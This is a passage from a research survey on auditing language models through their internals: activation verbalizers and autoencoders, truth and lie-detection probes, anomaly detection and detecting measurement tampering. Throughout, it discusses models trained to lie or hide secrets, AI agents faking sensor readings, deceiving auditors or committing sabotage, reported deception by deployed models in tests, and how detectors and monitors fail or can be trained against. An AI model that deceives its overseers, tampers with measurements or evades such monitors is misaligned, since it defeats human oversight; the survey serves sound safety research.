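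Chalmers's long-term aim is "thought logging", a running record of a system's beliefs, goals and other attitudes. Ordinary probes are badly suited to this because each one detects a single proposition chosen in advance. He describes a partial solution by Feng and colleagues, who used probes to find names and countries in a model's activations and another to match each name to its country. Together, these probes can identify propositions such as "Greg lives in Italy" without a separate probe for each, but only for kinds of fact chosen beforehand.

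An activation verbalizer learns during its own training to write output that looks like a log of thoughts. It can mention things nobody asked about and use phrases such as "the user is probably Russian" or "this feels like a test". Because the verbalizer's training produces this style, a sentence can sound like a report of a belief whatever the activation contains.

### Invented details in activation descriptions

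*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) measured how much Natural Language Autoencoders (NLAs) make up. An NLA learns to describe an activation well enough for a second network to reconstruct the activation from the description. A language model split each description into claims and compared them with the text the target model had been reading. In the four NLAs Anthropic has released for open models, the text contradicted or did not support 76% to 93% of the claims. For example, when one text gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, a description included the names "Kristopher Ellis", "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell".

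The descriptions were still informative enough that a reader who saw only them could pick the text's true continuation out of ten candidates at least 96% of the time. Lek and colleagues trained new NLAs on three models and found that as reconstruction improved, the descriptions became more useful but also less well supported and worse written.

A claim that the text does not support may still be true of the activation. The most valuable discovery in Anthropic's audit of Opus 4.6 was that the model took an English-speaking user for a Russian, and that claim would have counted as unsupported. So the 76% to 93% figure doesn't measure how many claims are wrong about the model. But the invented names show that an auditor can't assume a surprising claim is true.

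Lek and colleagues argue that the training reward misses some useful information. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point right, left, up or down. The description "horizontal" rules out two of the four directions, but the average of right and left is still zero, so the second network can't make a better single guess. Flow-NLA, their proposed fix, gives that network a noisy copy of the activation along with the description and rewards it for removing the noise. If the noisy copy lies between right and up, "horizontal" now helps because it excludes up. On Qwen, Gemma and Apertus models, Flow-NLA kept substantial gains in usefulness while unsupported claims increased less and the writing had fewer faults. The reward still involves no check of the claims, so it can favour unsupported wording.

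When a verbalizer answers a question wrongly, an auditor cannot tell whether it misread the activation or read it correctly and then reasoned badly. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) makes such errors easier to locate by dividing the work between two models. The first tries to reconstruct the original text from the activation without seeing any question, and the second answers questions from the reconstructed text alone. Training rewards reconstructions that preserve the general meaning, the details, and the names and numbers.

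On activations from Llama-3.1-8B, this method scored 0.63 for general meaning and 0.62 for details. The best earlier verbalizer scored 0.45 and 0.53, and an Activation Oracle scored 0.38 and 0.47. The new method also invented patients' names much less often in clinical summaries. However, the same model supplied both these scores and the training rewards, and 37% of the reconstructions were highly repetitive, up from under 2% before the training with those rewards. The larger limitation is that Zhao and colleagues reward faithfulness to the text, whereas an auditor usually has the text already and wants to know how the model interpreted it.

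### Descriptions that identify without describing

Šekrst and Geld argue that a description may identify an activation without describing it correctly. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) tested individual claims for this problem by changing one claim in a description to a false alternative, such as a different name, and leaving the rest alone. If the reconstruction of the activation becomes clearly worse, it depended on that claim.

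The descriptions from an NLA for Qwen2.5-7B allowed good reconstructions overall, but the reconstruction depended on only about 2% of 1,517 specific claims. Reconstruction survived paraphrasing of the descriptions but collapsed when Dingeto removed their content words. The reconstruction score therefore seems to reflect the general subject of a text and very little of the detail. The true share of claims that affect the reconstruction is probably higher than 2%, because the test is not very sensitive. A similar procedure detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time.

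Dingeto found another failure in small models trained on stories with a fixed template, where every fact that an activation could contain was known. In all five runs of standard training, the verbalizer and the reconstructor developed private codes, in which the verbalizer wrote something false and the reconstructor used it as a signal for something else. Dingeto exposed the codes by replacing the reconstructor with one trained separately. The new reconstructor made little use of the coded claims but still relied on the true ones.

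Rewarding the verbalizer for claims that the reconstruction depends on did not help, because the verbalizer only learned to rearrange its sentences. Dingeto's repair, RECAP, changes the target model instead. During training, extra linear classifiers make the model keep chosen facts in a form a probe can read. In the small models, new verbalizers then stated these facts correctly almost every time, and the codes disappeared. On Pythia-160M, a small pretrained model, verbalizers stated them correctly only 44% to 46% of the time, up from almost never without RECAP.

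The probe was more useful there than the verbalizer. It distinguished the verbalizer's true claims from its false ones with an AUC of 0.96, compared with 0.82 for a probe on a model without RECAP. Dingeto then edited descriptions to contain lies but still earn a high reconstruction score. On these, the probe's AUC was 0.95 with RECAP and 0.51, close to guessing, without it. But developers have to choose the facts in advance and train the model to keep them readable, so RECAP could help them monitor a known danger but doesn't help an auditor look for unknown ones.

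### Copying the text

A verbalizer may also recover the nearby words from an activation and answer from those words alone, which researchers call text inversion. Its answers could then be correct and detailed but no more informative than those of a person who had read the transcript. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) give text inversion as one reason oracles are hard to evaluate, and list invented and vague answers as further problems. They made four changes to the training, including using text written by the target model and supplying activations from more layers. The oracles became only slightly more capable, but considerably more convenient to use.

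The best reply to this objection is to keep the text the same and change the model. In *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three copies of each of four open models to hint at a secret word ("moon", "ship" or "snow") without saying it. They gave all the copies the same requests for the secret, with none of the three words in the requests, and generated a description for every token of the requests.

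The descriptions included a copy's own secret word at 12% to 25% of the tokens, and another copy's word at no more than 2.8%. The word must have come from the activations. The verbalizer couldn't have taken it from the text, which was the same for every copy. It also couldn't have recalled the word from its own training, as it might have in Anthropic's auditing game, because Torrielli and colleagues used verbalizers trained only on the original models.

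This is strong evidence that verbalizers can read information a model has learned but doesn't output. It may overstate how easily verbalizers would read other secrets, since Cywiński and colleagues found that the way they trained the model for this word game had made the secret unusually easy to read. It also doesn't show that the model holds a belief, because a secret word can be active in a model without the model believing anything about it.

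An omission from a description is even weaker evidence. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes what an activation contains from what an oracle can describe, and a concept may be present in the activation but missing from the description. If a description includes no suspicion or hidden aim, an auditor therefore can't conclude that the model has none.

### What causal tests add

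Šekrst and Geld take their standard for causal tests from an experiment in which Anthropic researchers asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The researchers found a feature that seemed to stand for Texas and became active before the model answered "Austin". When they replaced it with a feature for California, the model answered "Sacramento". If the original feature had meant something else, the replacement would probably not have produced that specific answer.

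An experiment like this rules out the uncle's case, where the information is present but the model never uses it. It also tests a description independently of how convincing it sounds. Some uncertainty remains because the researchers found the features with a second network, built to imitate Claude in a more readable form, although Claude itself produced the answer "Sacramento".

Causal tests are less useful for showing what kind of state the researchers have changed. In the audit of Opus 4.6, editing "rewarded" to "penalised" in the descriptions made the model choose odd numbers instead of even ones. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took this as evidence about what the model believed. Šekrst and Geld reply that adding the edited direction may work like adding a sentence to the prompt. The state could be a belief about the reward, a record of the instructions or a tendency towards certain answers,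 and the edit would have the same effect in each case.

Testing more consequences can narrow the possibilities. Chalmers discusses experiments in which researchers edited a model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The model then advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome, as expected if its belief had changed. But it did not name the Eiffel Tower when completing "Rome has a tower called", so the edit had changed something narrower than a belief about where the tower is.

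A similar approach could help separate a model's own view from its view of someone else's. Suppose a user thinks a museum closes at six, but the model has read that it closes at five. Editing the model's own belief should change the plans it makes for other visitors, while editing its record of the user's belief should mainly change its prediction of when this user will arrive. If an edit changes only what the model tells the user, researchers can't tell whether it altered the model's belief about the museum or its idea of what the user wants to hear.

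The test works because the researchers know the user is wrong. If they also thought the museum closed at six, they would have no reason to look for two different representations, and a probe for the user's opinion would seem to detect the truth.

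## Whether the reading holds where nobody can check the answer

Researchers most need a probe for questions that are too hard for them to answer, but they can only fit it on questions they can label. They then have to trust that it detects the same thing in both cases.

Researchers can test whether a method would work on questions nobody can answer by using hard questions whose answers they know but withhold from the method. They fit a probe on easy questions, apply it to the hard ones, and then score it against the withheld answers. The model should also answer the hard questions wrongly, because otherwise researchers could just ask it. Failing this test is a strong reason to distrust a method, but passing is weaker evidence in its favor, because questions that nobody can answer may differ from questions whose answers were only withheld.

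### Quirky models

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) ran an early test of this kind in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*. They assembled twelve sets of two-choice questions on subjects such as arithmetic, cities and science, and fine-tuned eight language models (410 million to 12 billion parameters) separately on each set. The resulting 96 "quirky" models learned to answer correctly when the prompt mentioned Alice and to make systematic mistakes when it mentioned Bob.

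Bob's mistakes follow a different rule in each set of questions. In the addition problems, he accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, so he thinks 25 + 31 is 66. In geography, he thinks the biggest city in a region is always its capital. The researchers ranked the questions by difficulty, using the size of the smaller number for addition, and called the easiest quarter easy and the hardest quarter hard.

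In Alice's prompts, the correct answer is also the one the model has learned to give, so a probe fitted there could learn to detect either. The two differ in Bob's prompts. In the main test, Mallen and colleagues therefore fitted probes on Alice's easy questions and applied them to Bob's hard ones. They measured the share of the performance gap that a probe recovered:

share recovered = (AUC of probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

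The floor is the AUC of a probe trained to predict Bob's answers, 0.53, and the ceiling is the AUC that a probe trained on correct answers in Alice's prompts reached on her hard questions, 0.87. The best probe was a logistic regression that used the activations for both possible answers to each question. It scored 0.79, recovering about 75% of the gap between floor and ceiling. It recovered 89% when the test questions were no harder than the training questions. The share recovered varied a good deal by subject, and was 92% on questions about which hemisphere a city is in but only 40% on science questions.

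Probes in the middle layers worked best. Early layers contained little useful information. In later layers, a probe fitted on Alice's prompts sometimes predicted Bob's wrong answer instead of the right one. The right answer was still present in the last layer, where a probe trained on correct labels in Bob's prompts could read it almost as well as in Alice's. A likely explanation is that the model computes the right answer first and then the answer the character will give, so late layers contain both. The two match in Alice's prompts, so a probe fitted there could learn either one.

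Researchers therefore need a way to choose a layer without seeing the withheld answers. Mallen and colleagues measured how far each layer's AUC on familiar questions was above 0.5, then chose the earliest layer with at least 95% of the best layer's margin. If the best layer scored 0.90, for example, they would choose the earliest one that scored at least 0.88.

CCS recovered 54% of the gap when fitted on Alice's easy questions, but only 15% when Mallen and colleagues fitted it on all the questions, including Bob's hard ones. CCS needs no labels, so researchers can fit it directly on hard questions, which ought to be its main advantage.

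These results are encouraging, but fine-tuning had taught the models what Alice says as well as what Bob says. A probe might have read "what Alice would answer" even in Bob's prompts, and this test can't distinguish that from the truth because Alice is always right. A model that has only learned to imitate its evaluators' mistakes may not represent any such character.

#### Detecting unusual processing

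Another approach is to detect when a model is working in an unusual way, without trying to read the right answer. Mallen and colleagues recorded the outputs of probes at every layer on Alice's easy questions and measured how far a new example was from that normal pattern:

distance = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)),

where x is the list of probe outputs, μ is its average on the normal examples, and Σ describes how the outputs usually vary. A difference counts for more if that output rarely changes. With the best probes, this distance separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard questions with an average AUC of 0.95.

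That figure was partly an artefact. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, pointed out that every normal example contained the name Alice, so a detector could do well just by noticing that the name was missing. They replaced Alice and Bob with 16 names each and tested the detectors on names absent from the normal examples. This made detection harder on most tasks. Measuring distance directly on activations gave an average AUC of 0.82 for Mistral 7B and 0.74 for the more capable Llama 3.1 8B.

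The Llama detectors averaged 0.89 to 0.97 on arithmetic tasks but 0.42 to 0.53 on the others. On some of the non-arithmetic tasks, the model had not really learned to behave differently for the two kinds of name, so there was little to detect. On two others the model had learned to do so, but the detectors still mostly failed. The probes for right answers are less vulnerable to the problem with names because they were fitted only on Alice's prompts, not trained to distinguish her from Bob.

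### Faked sensor readings

A model might also produce false evidence of success. Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, built four datasets to study this, including a small version of the SmartVault written in Python. The vault is a list that initially contains a diamond. A protector and a robber act on it through lines of code. Three sensors then check whether the vault contains something as shiny as a diamond, whether it contains something as hard as a diamond, and whether its printed description includes the word "Diamond". In one example the robber takes the diamond, but all three readings stay positive because a hard rock is still in the vault and the protector's code has faked the other two.

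The researchers had a trusted set of examples, with actions too simple to involve tampering, and an untrusted set, for which they withheld the true outcomes. They fine-tuned a model to predict the three sensor readings and then tried to separate real successes from fake ones. The two cannot be told apart from the readings alone, because all three are positive in both cases.

One of the better methods used examples in which the sensors disagreed. If the diamond is really there, all three sensors should be positive, so disagreement suggests that someone tampered with some sensors but not others. Roger and colleagues fitted a probe to distinguish these examples from trusted ones, then applied it to examples where every sensor was positive. If the activations looked like those from failed tampering, the positive readings were probably fake. Another method first erased the direction in the activations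 that best matched "all sensors are positive", so that a probe fitted on trusted examples would have to rely on something else.

Both methods beat simple baselines on the vault dataset, though the paper gives conflicting accounts of how close they came to a probe trained on the true answers. The disagreement method also did best on a set of stories in which an AI has to make a profit and may deceive its auditors, but it was far from perfect. Some of the simpler probes ranked fake successes above real ones.

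No method beat the simplest baselines at judging whether a program that passed its tests was correct. For example, a function that should add x and y might return 2x, which passes if the tests are 1 + 1 and 2 + 2. Roger and colleagues note that this dataset has no failed tampering that leaves strong evidence, although they aren't sure that this explains the result. The disagreement method assumes that tampering sometimes fails and that failed and successful attempts look alike inside the model, so it would have nothing to learn from if every attempt succeeded.

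### Harder questions and larger models

More recent work has tested how well truth probes fitted on simple facts work on more complex material. According to *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025), probes fitted on single facts in Llama-3.1-8B also worked on pairs of facts joined by "and" or "or". But Poulis and colleagues found that probes fitted on simple facts did badly on harder factual tasks, whatever instructions the prompt contained. Some of these tasks seem to require counting how many cities in a list belong to a country.

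A probe trained on simple facts may fail on a harder task because it misses an answer the model represents, or because the model has not worked out the answer. A better probe could help only in the first case. On one of the harder tasks, a probe trained on the task itself was almost perfect, so the model did represent the answer and the probes for simple facts missed it. On another, even a probe trained directly on the task reached an AUC of only about 0.8, so the model may often not have worked out the answer.

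In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested probes and prompting methods on Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. They wanted conditions closer to those in which people would need such methods. They trained their easy-to-hard probe only on statements about which of two numbers is larger.

One problem was that something other than truth can stand out more in the activations, as Farquhar and colleagues had found with CCS. When a character in the prompt agreed with a randomly chosen one of two solutions to a mathematics problem, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation usually lowered accuracy by less than 5 points. When the task was to judge whether political statements were factually correct, almost every method's answers matched the statements'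 political leaning better than their truth. This included the probe trained on numbers, so training on correct labels for an easy task did not prevent the problem.

The same probe, though trained on numbers, did much better at detecting malicious computer commands. It reached an AUC of 0.87 on the 70-billion-parameter model, while no other method exceeded 0.75 when at least 99% of the unlabelled training examples were safe. On the smaller model, the probe reached only 0.67. Canavan and colleagues also tried combining many probes, and combining CCS with labelled easy examples. Both helped in some cases, but neither was reliable. They warn that in real use, where nobody would have the answers, such failures could go unnoticed until they do serious harm.

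Detection may be easier in larger models. *Telling FIBS* also tested its probes on SHADE-Arena, a set of scenarios in which AI agents may commit sabotage. Almost every probe improved with model size in two model families, and most scored above 0.90 on the largest models.

A monitor needs a cut-off for raising an alarm, and AUC doesn't measure how well any particular cut-off works. One chosen on familiar text can work poorly elsewhere. Cooney and colleagues set the cut-off on ordinary chat and tested a probe on models trained to keep secrets. Its AUC was 0.75, but its balanced accuracy was 0.52, about the same as guessing. They also reanalysed a well-known lie-detection probe that Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues published in 2025. After they corrected an error in how the code set the cut-off, the probe's detection rate fell to 73%, from a reported rate of at least 96% with 1% false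 alarms.

#### Going beyond human labels without internals

Methods that don't read activations can also get better answers than people can provide. ICM, which needs no labels, looks for a set of answers that are logically consistent and that a model can easily predict from one another, as measured by its output probabilities. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, it reached 80% accuracy on a task where five human annotators reached 60%, and it did as well as training on the correct answers.

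In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to judge users' answers to one-digit sums. The rewards partly favoured agreeing with the user even when the user was wrong, and each prompt stated how easily the evaluator could be swayed. The researchers then tested the model with a description that never appeared in training, of an evaluator who could not be swayed at all.

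The model approved 22% of wrong answers, compared with 48% when training included no descriptions. The results varied widely because three of the nine training runs failed to produce the effect. A model trained this way might still be an evaluation simulator, but simulating an evaluator who never makes mistakes would be nearly as useful as honesty. It is unclear whether a model could do this on questions much harder than one-digit sums, where it would need to predict accurately what a perfect evaluator would conclude.

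### When the model has no matching concept

So far the hard questions have been ones that the model could represent in the same terms as the researchers. Friedl and colleagues had to assume these shared terms in their impossibility proof, but the assumption may not always hold. If a model uses different concepts, a question may have no counterpart inside it, and then no direction in the activations corresponds to the answer.

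Othello-GPT, which represents discs as "mine" and "yours" instead of "black" and "white", is a mild example. A nonlinear probe could still read the colours, but *linear vs non linear probes for interpretability* points out that this shows only that the probe can compute the colours from something the model represents, not that the model represents the colours. The more of the computation a probe does itself, the more it has to learn from its training examples, which are all easy ones.

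The SmartVault could involve a more serious mismatch, in which the predictor doesn't track what the vault's owners want to know. Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* notes that different predictors can produce the same pattern of camera readings in different ways. Suppose that one predictor tracks whether a diamond-shaped carbon crystal is on the pedestal, while the owners want to know whether their own diamond is there. The two questions have the same answer in every example the owners can label, but different answers once a thief swaps the diamond for a perfect synthetic copy. A probe fitted on the labeled examples would still report that the diamond is safe. Unless the predictor also tracks where each stone came from, it has no better variable for the probe to find.

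There are good reasons to expect models to share many human concepts. Language models learn from text that people wrote, and having some concept of diamonds makes it easier to predict what someone will write about one. AlphaZero arrived at many human chess concepts by playing against itself, so the overlap does not come only from imitating people. Mallen and colleagues found that probes recovered more of the gap in more capable models, although the largest had only 12 billion parameters.

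On the other hand, there is less reason to expect a system to keep human concepts once it becomes better than people at a task. Lomasov and colleagues read human chess concepts much less accurately from deep layers than from early ones, and AlphaZero had concepts that were new to grandmasters. A model that learns mostly from whether its actions succeed, as AlphaZero did, may be more likely to develop its own concepts than one that learns from text. The evidence on both sides comes mostly from games and familiar facts, where people can recognise a concept when they find it, so it suggests that shared concepts are common, but not that they extend to questions people can't check.

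A mismatch can also be hard to notice, because a probe gives a score whether or not the question has an answer. Canavan and colleagues tested this by mixing solutions to mathematics problems with political opinions, which have no agreed answer. A good method would give the opinions scores in the middle. But every method that used no labels for the mixed set gave them scores almost as extreme as those for the mathematics, including some methods that judged the mathematics well. The mixture was artificial, but the result suggests that an extreme score isn't evidence that a model has a definite view.

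Label-free methods are also limited to distinctions that are already prominent in the model. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* illustrates this with an imaginary reader who prefers any poem that mentions the sun. Asking the model which of two poems is better doesn't prompt it to compare them on that basis, so ICM fails to find the preference.

### Models trained to lie

Most evidence about detecting lies comes from models that researchers instructed or trained to deceive. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) contrasts this work with tests in which OpenAI's o1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and other models deceived people without being trained to. A detector that works on the first kind of deception may not work on the second.

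Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers don't yet have the examples they need to test whether a deception detector works. A poker player who bluffs is deceiving strategically, because the bluff depends on what an opponent will believe. A dog that whines at the door may only have learned that whining gets it into the garden. If it keeps whining when its owner is clearly sceptical, it is probably acting from habit. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice may be more like the dog. A detector could therefore recognise this model's behaviour and still miss strategic deception, or the reverse.

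It is also unclear whether a model instructed to deceive is lying, because it may be playing a part or may accept what it has been told. Smith and colleagues told Google's Gemini in a prompt that it was Qwen, and found it very hard to get Gemini to drop the claim, which suggests that Gemini had come to believe it. With prompts from a popular honesty benchmark, telling the model that it could stop roleplaying almost always got it to drop its claim. A probe that detects no lie in the Qwen case may be correct, since Gemini may not be lying.

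Cooney and colleagues tried to do better by training test models to hold hidden beliefs. Some models believed that the user was a woman, or that the user was a man, but denied knowing. To check the belief, the researchers asked for French translations, because the French for words such as "went" takes a different form for a woman. On tests of this kind, their version of Qwen 3.6 acted on the hidden belief 78% of the time. An earlier test model, which was supposed to believe its user was female, still assumed the user was male 23% of the time.

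The training itself seems to cause at least one detector's poor results on these models. This probe, which reads the model's activations as it answers the question "did you lie?", had a median balanced accuracy of 0.81 on models that were told to lie and 0.65 on the trained ones. It scored 0.85 when a prompt, instead of training, gave the model its secret about the user's gender. This suggests that how a model came to lie can affect detection as much as what it lies about. Detection could be easier or harder on models that learn to deceive in some other way during ordinary training.

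Better test models can't fully solve this problem. To show that a model is lying, researchers have to find out what it believes, which is already a kind of lie detection. As Cooney and colleagues point out, researchers can therefore only build verified test models whose lies are detectable in at least some setting. A model that concealed a belief in every setting would be left out of the test. Test models also usually have no reason to evade the detector, but training a model against a probe can make the probe fail.

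Smith and colleagues accept that detectors developed on simple lies might work on strategic ones, but object that nobody can currently demonstrate that they do. How much this matters depends on how the detector is used. Cooney and colleagues note that an auditor who wants a reason to look more closely at a model needs much less certainty than a developer who wants to be 95% sure that a model has no hidden goal. The auditor could benefit from a detector that responds to misbehaviour in general, even if it can't show whether the model is lying.

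## Whether domain-specific structure beats general methods

A probe that worked equally well on every subject would save researchers from studying how a model handles each one. In Othello, researchers could read the board state from a model's internals almost perfectly, but only because they already knew the squares, the pieces and the rules. A general method doesn't use such knowledge, so it works only if models represent different subjects in similar ways.

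### One truth direction or many

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024) argue in *Truth is Universal* that models represent truth in much the same way across topics and phrasings. They trained probes on simple statements about a few topics, including some statements that contained "not". In models from the Llama and Gemma families, two directions in the models' activations were enough to separate true statements from false ones. True statements always fall on the same side along the first direction, while the true and false sides swap along the second when a statement contains "not".

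In an invented example, the first number in an activation is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones. The second number is 3 for true statements without "not" and false statements with it, and −3 for the rest. True statements without "not" are then at (1, 3) and false ones at (−1, −3), so a difference-of-means probe trained only on these has the direction (2, 6). It scores true statements with "not", at (1, −3), as −16 and false ones, at (−1, 3), as 16, so it misclassifies both groups. If the training set includes equal numbers of statements with and without "not", the second number averages out, the direction becomes (2, 0), and the probe classifies all four groups correctly.

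Bürger and colleagues trained their classifier on both kinds, and it was 94% accurate on simple statements. On 52 more realistic scenarios in which a model might lie, it was 95% accurate (93.8% in a later presentation), compared with 79% for logistic regression and 73% for CCS.

Orgad, Toker and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024). They asked four models, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, questions from ten datasets, including trivia, mathematics, common sense and film reviews. They trained probes to detect wrong answers from the activation at the words that contain the answer, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut. For one Mistral model, the probes' AUC was 0.85 on trivia and 0.92 on mathematics, compared with 0.75 and 0.71 for the best measure based on the model's outputs.

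When Orgad and colleagues tested each probe on the other datasets, most scores stayed above 0.5. But the model's output scores alone usually did about as well, so reading the activations added little. The exceptions were mostly pairs of datasets that require the same skill, such as recalling facts or using common sense. Transfer was probably even weaker than the scores suggest, because the researchers scored a probe that was consistently wrong on a new dataset as if someone had known to reverse its answers.

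These results conflict less than they seem to. Bürger and colleagues studied models that were reading statements or lying about things they knew. Orgad and colleagues studied models that were trying to answer correctly and failing, often because they didn't know the answer. Even if a model represents falsehoods it recognizes in a single way, the signs of a failed calculation need not resemble those of a half-remembered name. A general lie detector could therefore work on a model even if detecting its errors requires a separate detector for each skill.

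### Later tests of a universal direction

Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, trained a separate error-detecting probe on each of seven datasets and compared the probes' directions. The cosine similarity between them was usually below 0.5, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means directions at right angles. A probe trained on six of the datasets together did not work well on the seventh, and neither did the best weighted combination of the six separate probes.

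Cosine similarity can be misleading, because it counts every number in an activation equally, including numbers that barely vary. Ying and colleagues therefore weight the comparison by how much the activations vary:

cos_Σ(a, b) = aᵀΣb / √(aᵀΣa · bᵀΣb),

where a and b are the weights of two probes and Σ describes the variation in the test data. Suppose the probes are (1, 2) and (1, −2), and the two numbers in the activations vary independently, with variances of 100 and 0.01. Ordinary cosine similarity is −0.6, but the weighted version is about 0.999, because the probes disagree only about a number that hardly changes. In tests on Llama-3.3-70B, the weighted version predicted almost perfectly how well a probe would transfer (R² = 0.98, compared with 0.56 for the ordinary version).

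This weakens the argument from the angles between probes, but Azizian and colleagues also measured transfer directly and found it poor. To explain the mixed results, Ying and colleagues propose that general and narrow truth directions coexist in the same model. They trained a probe on many kinds of truth and lying together, removed its direction from the activations, and repeated the process with a new probe. Each of the first five directions worked well across domains. After removing the shared directions, they could still find others that worked in one domain but were close to guessing elsewhere. A probe trained on one domain may combine both kinds of direction, so it could transfer well in some cases and fail in others.

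A general direction is less useful if researchers need examples from every domain to find it. Ying and colleagues tested their joint probe only on new examples from its training domains. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) report more encouraging results in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*. Training on more than 40 varied datasets improved transfer to other tasks, which they took as support for a single boundary between true and false.

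How well a probe transfers may depend more on the number of steps in a problem than on its subject. Poulis and colleagues trained a probe on equations with one operation, such as "37 + 15 = 52", and it separated true statements about cities from false ones with an average AUC of 0.96. But a probe trained on statements about how many of two cities are in a given country reached only 0.57 on lists of five cities. A probe trained on the longer lists reached 0.82.

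Poulis and colleagues also found that Bürger and colleagues' two directions describe one stage of a model's processing. In Llama-3.1-8B, the direction that reverses when a statement is negated dominates at layer 7. The two directions are about equally important at layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied, and the general direction dominates in later layers.

Some failures may come from how researchers label the data. A probe trained on a model's own answers can learn to rely on their length or style. *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* describes a way to remove these clues by adding "True" or "False" after each answer and training the probe to detect whether the added word is right. Right and wrong answers appear equally often with each word, so length and style no longer help. Probes trained this way on one trivia dataset did better than ordinary probes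 in five of six tests on new datasets, with AUCs of 0.57 to 0.74. They did worse on the original dataset in two of three models. They also read a different token than the ordinary probes, so the labels may not explain the whole improvement. Since all the datasets test factual recall, the result is compatible with Orgad and colleagues' view that error detectors work within a skill.

Truth probes may work better on larger models. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* reports that truth directions are more consistent in more capable models, and most of the negative results come from models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. For now, a truth probe will probably lose accuracy on an unfamiliar kind of problem, and it's hard to predict how much.

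### Activation verbalizers trained on one model

Researchers can specialise an activation verbalizer by training it on activations from the model they want to audit. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, from July 2026, reports that this made performance worse. The researchers trained copies of Qwen3-8B to play Taboo, with secret words such as "leaf" and "moon". They then trained a separate Activation Oracle on each copy's activations, using the same general questions and answers as for an ordinary oracle.

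On the copies trained only to play this game, an oracle trained on the original model named the secret word 94% of the time. Oracles trained on a copy with a different secret named it 71% of the time, and oracles trained on a copy with the same secret named it 35% of the time. The failure was specific to the shared word. When a model had both "leaf" and "moon" as secrets, the oracle trained on a "leaf" copy tended to miss "leaf" and find "moon". A linear probe could still read the missing word from the oracle's own activations, so the oracle had the information but did not report it.

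The oracle probably learned to treat the secret as background, because the secret influenced the activations throughout the oracle's training but was never the answer to a question. By contrast, Blasi Núñez and colleagues rewarded Natural Language Autoencoders (NLAs) for naming the secret words of six retrained models, then tested them on seven models with other secrets. The share of descriptions that named the right word rose from 9% to 36% for Qwen2.5-7B, but only from 6% to 10% for Gemma-3-12B. Specialised training can therefore help a verbalizer if it rewards reporting the kind of thing an auditor wants to find.

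### Reading what retraining changed

The NLAs in that experiment did not describe ordinary activations. Blasi Núñez and colleagues gave the same text to a retrained model and its original, and subtracted one activation from the other:

Δ = h_retrained − h_original.

Subtracting one activation from the other removes whatever they share, such as the topic and grammar of the text. Suppose the original activation is (5, 1, 0) and the retrained one is (5, 1, 0.4). The change is only about 8% as long as the retrained activation, but the difference, (0, 0, 0.4), contains only the change. NLAs rescale every input to a fixed length, so even a small change becomes prominent.

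Even without the extra training, descriptions of the difference named the secret word for most of the test models, which came from four original models with 20 secrets each. The most informative activations came before the user's message, so an auditor wouldn't need a clever question or even a reply from the model. But the descriptions often mentioned "book" and "song" whatever the secret was, so a correct answer for those two words is weak evidence.

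The subtraction works because the auditor knows something about the model's history. If the model learned a secret during retraining, the auditor can ignore everything the original model already represented in the same way. This structural knowledge is useful for any subject, but the auditor needs a copy of the original model and can't use the subtraction to find what both models know. Heavy retraining also causes problems. The NLA for Qwen2.5-7B could not usefully reconstruct activations from a version trained on more than five trillion additional tokens, many of them code.

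In a harder test, similar to one that Karvonen and colleagues gave their oracles, an auditing agent had to work out what three models had learned from bad advice. It scored an average of 2.67 out of 5 with descriptions from NLAs, 3.18 with an Activation Oracle, and 3.55 with the Activation Difference Lens, which combines several simpler techniques and needs no training. An agent that could only question the models scored 1.80, but it was limited to five prompts, so its low score is weak evidence against questioning.

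### Feature dictionaries and targeted probes

A sparse autoencoder is a general method, because its dictionary of features is meant to cover whatever a model represents. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether such dictionaries help detect harmful intent in users' prompts when the prompts differ from those in training. Ordinary linear probes did better, although one might expect a clean feature for harmful intent to transfer better than a direction fitted to particular examples. Because of this result and parallel work, the team made basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

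*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* reports a broader comparison, in which probes that used dictionary features beat standard methods on some datasets. But when researchers could choose whichever method worked best, adding these probes to the standard options brought no consistent improvement. The dictionaries also seemed promising for finding misleading patterns and poor-quality data, but simpler methods gave similar results.

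One possible reason is that many useful features are missing from the dictionaries. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested four leading designs on artificial data with known true features. Three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, even though they explained about 71% of the variance. A dictionary can therefore reconstruct activations fairly well using the wrong features. Nobody can run the same test on a real language model, because its true features are unknown.

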